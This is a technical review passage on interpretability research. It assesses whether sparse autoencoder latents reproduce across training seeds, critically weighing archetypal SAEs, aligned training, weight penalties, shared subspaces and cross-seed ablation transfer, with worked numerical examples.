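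Brzozowski and Chung tested this for SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k = 20$ on layer 6 of Pythia 160M. With shared starting weights, the distance between archetypal runs stayed at zero. With random starting weights, it began at about 0.88, close to the 0.87 we would expect between unrelated directions in a space of this size. After 50 million tokens it had fallen to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starting weights. So runs with the convex hull constraint ended up about twice as far apart as runs without it. Brzozowski and Chung describe this as convergence at half the rate. That overstates the difference if both kinds of SAE started near 0.88, because the distance then fell by 0.53 with the constraint and 0.71 without it.

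They also trained SAEs with the original authors' example settings, on a vision model (DINOv2) and on Pythia. The table gives one-to-one distances between runs and the share of variance explained:

| SAE | Distance, vision | Variance explained, vision | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
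| TopK, same shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE that starts from the cluster centres is more stable than an archetypal one and reconstructs better. In the last two rows, the runs started at a distance of zero from each other and moved apart, so neither row shows stabilisation. The experiments cover one layer of one language model and a single class of images, without a search over settings. They don't rule out that archetypal SAEs have a benefit elsewhere, but the original comparison gives no evidence of one.

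#### Why the activations have to be centred

Cosines measure angles from the origin, so vectors far from the origin in roughly the same direction look alike. For example, cluster centres at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

On Pythia 160M, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 afterwards. On the vision model, it fell from 0.298 to about zero. An archetypal SAE trained on uncentred activations therefore scores better on stability just because its decoder vectors stay near the data. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a preprocessing step that would centre the activations, but *Ablating Archetypes* found no such step in the public code.

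The average activation has to be subtracted before clustering and training. In an ordinary SAE, the decoder bias can hold this average, and the decoder vectors are then offsets from it, so subtracting the average from the trained vectors would distort them.

### Aligned training's results across seeds

Brzozowski and Chung tested aligned training on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and $k = 20$. They tracked the nearest-neighbour distance between the decoder vectors of different runs. The aligned TopK SAEs were closer to each other than the standard ones were throughout training, and the gap opened early and kept widening. The results are shown as curves without numbers, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

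Brzozowski and Chung plot their curves over the whole of training, which is the right method by the standard of *Ablating Archetypes*. They don't report whether the activations were centred, how many pairs of runs the curves average, or whether the data order varied. The early gap doesn't rule out an effect of initialisation, contrary to their argument, because a better starting relation between encoder and decoder could help most in the first steps.

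Dead latents are a more serious alternative explanation. The distance is an average over all latents, and aligned training also left fewer latents dead in this setting. If a latent dies early, its decoder vector stays near its random initialization, so its cosine similarity to the closest match in another run is typically only about 0.09.

Suppose 20% of latents are dead in the standard SAEs and none in the aligned ones, and live latents agree equally well in both. (The 20% is only for illustration.) The average cosines would then be:

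| Agreement among live latents | Standard | Aligned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, early in training | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.8, late in training | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

Dead latents alone would therefore produce a gap that opens early and widens, which matches the curves. Their actual contribution could be smaller, because the extra live latents in an aligned SAE may be rare ones that agree poorly across runs. Averaging only over latents that are alive in their own run would separate the two effects.

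Brzozowski and Chung instead say the constraint removes the rotational freedom between encoder and decoder. But it removes only one dimension of that freedom per latent, so if live latents do agree better across seeds, the more likely cause is how the constraint changes training.

The standard SAEs may also have needed more data. Brzozowski and Chung trained most of their SAEs on 50 million tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs of the same size on the same layer, by default on 1 billion tokens, and found that only 2.4% of latents almost never reappeared in other runs, while 48% almost always did. Aligned training might reach similar agreement with less data, which would be useful, but the published curves don't show whether its advantage lasts with more data.

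### A weight penalty and a much smaller dictionary

Jedryszek and Crook greatly increased agreement between seeds by adding an L2 weight penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. They kept the decoder vectors at unit length, so the penalty could only shrink the encoder. Across three seeds, the share of live latents that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. The average nearest-neighbour cosine among live latents rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

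Steering also succeeded more often with the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live latents from each SAE at $k = 40$, labelled them automatically, and steered with each labelled latent on three prompts. A language model judged whether the output had moved towards the label. The success rate was 6.3% (57 of 900 attempts) without the penalty and 13.0% (72 of 555) with it.

The second rate leaves out the 115 latents from the penalised SAE that had no valid label, but someone who picks a live latent at random might get one of these. If we count them as failures, the rate is 72 of 900, or 8.0%, which is too close to 6.3% to be clear evidence of an improvement. The penalty may still help people who steer only with latents that have usable labels.

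The penalty cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699, but it seems to have done more than delete latents that the runs didn't share. The number of shared latents rose from about 328 (2% of 16,384) to about 595 (35% of 1,699).

But an SAE with 1,700 latents from the start might do just as well without a penalty. Smaller dictionaries agree better across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that dictionary size explains much of the benefit, though they didn't train a smaller SAE to check. At $k = 40$, the live decoder vectors were about as close to perpendicular with the penalty as without it, so they attribute the better steering to the removal of redundant latents.

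Aligned training could also separate the effects, because the penalty can't shrink aligned latents to zero. If agreement across seeds still rose while the number of live latents stayed the same, a smaller dictionary couldn't explain the increase.

The unpenalised baseline also looks unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of its latents had a decoder vector close to one in another run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the same layer of the same model. At $k = 64$ and 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents had a close match in both other runs. Excluding latents that matched in only one other run, the share that matched in both grew from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion. Dictionary size and training length may therefore explain part of the baseline's instability, and the penalty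 might help less with a better-trained baseline.

### When runs share a subspace but not its vectors

So far, a latent counts as reproducible only if another run has nearly the same vector. Gerasimov and colleagues studied the latents that have no such match. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. They call a latent stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable.

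The unstable latents mattered less individually. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents' labels often described spelling, and 39% mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Even so, they weren't just noise. The unstable latents of different runs occupied similar subspaces, with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones. A small example shows how runs can share a subspace but none of its vectors:

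| Run | Decoder vectors |
|---|---|
| First | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Second | (−1, 0), (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) |

Each set can produce any point in the plane from at most two vectors with positive activations. But each vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its closest counterpart in the other set, so no latents count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues got a similar result with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the plane, but individual latents for it reappeared only about 25% of the time, while latents for the other 80 features almost always reappeared.

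Agreement between subspaces should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. A random subspace with $r$ of $n$ dimensions contains on average a fraction $r/n$ of any vector's squared length. The unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of a vector's squared length, and some overlap between runs is inevitable. The artificial data show that the mechanism is possible, but not how much of the instability it explains.

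Stability still distinguishes trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still had high interpretability scores. However, pursuing stability alone can worsen reconstruction. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had under 1% unstable latents but explained only 83–86% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at $k = 64$. Song and colleagues instead found TopK more consistent than ReLU, and different rates of dead latents may explain part of this disagreement. Aligned TopK SAEs didn't sacrifice reconstruction for agreement in this way, since their reconstruction improved at low L0.

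Combining several ordinary runs can also produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from different runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the latents most likely to reappear, and briefly tuned the resulting dictionary. It nearly matched the original explained variance, but the method requires training several SAEs to obtain one.

### Crowded latents and matching activations

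Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours tend to be more reproducible across seeds. They had expected the opposite, as we might if runs choose different vectors within a shared subspace. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. When a stable latent was randomly paired with an unstable one, the stable latent was more crowded about 82% of the time. Firing rate, the more obvious predictor, ranked only 61% of pairs correctly.

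A crowded latent could pass the threshold by matching any of several nearby vectors in the other run. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared which tokens the latents fired on. Matched latents had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost none, so the matches were usually real. This is compatible with the subspace account, which concerns latents that fail to match. But it suggests caution with penalties that push decoder vectors apart, because the latents they affect most may include many of the reproducible ones.

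Lim and colleagues also show that dead latents explain only part of the low agreement at $k = 256$, where 69% of latents were dead and only 3.4% of the whole dictionary was stable. Among live latents, about 16% were stable, still far below the 64% at $k = 64$. All their runs used the same data order, which probably made agreement higher than it would be across fully independent runs.

### Do matched latents have the same effect?

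People who edit a model by removing a latent need the removal of its match from another run to have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, separately removed that of its match, and compared the resulting changes in the model's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

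| Model and layer | Latents | Matched pairs that passed | Passed, if both cosines exceeded 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a second SAE with random decoder vectors. No pair with a cosine below 0.7 passed in these settings either, so a high cosine was necessary but not sufficient to pass. Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder vector but moved the encoder vectors to other latents. Every matched pair then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed.

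Sharing a subspace isn't enough for this purpose. On the input (0.5, 0.87), the first run in the plane example can activate (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87), each at 1. Removing the first leaves (−0.5, 0.87). The second run can represent the same input with its latent (0.5, 0.87) alone, and removing any amount of that vector can't leave (−0.5, 0.87). In Li's experiments also, even a fitted combination of all the latents in the second run rarely reproduced the effect of a latent without a good match.

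A cheaper test compares what two latents add at the layer itself. With unit-length decoder vectors, the relative squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' activations over many tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. With the same 25% limit, this rule wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs. Even with the best possible $r$, the difference is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so a pair needs $c\rho$ of at least 0.87 to pass. A decoder cosine of 0.7 is therefore too low for transferring edits, even if the two latents fire identically.

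This measure would suit aligned training well because two aligned runs can learn the same decoder vector but different encoder vectors, making their latents fire on different tokens. The published curves would not show this difference, since they compare only decoder vectors.
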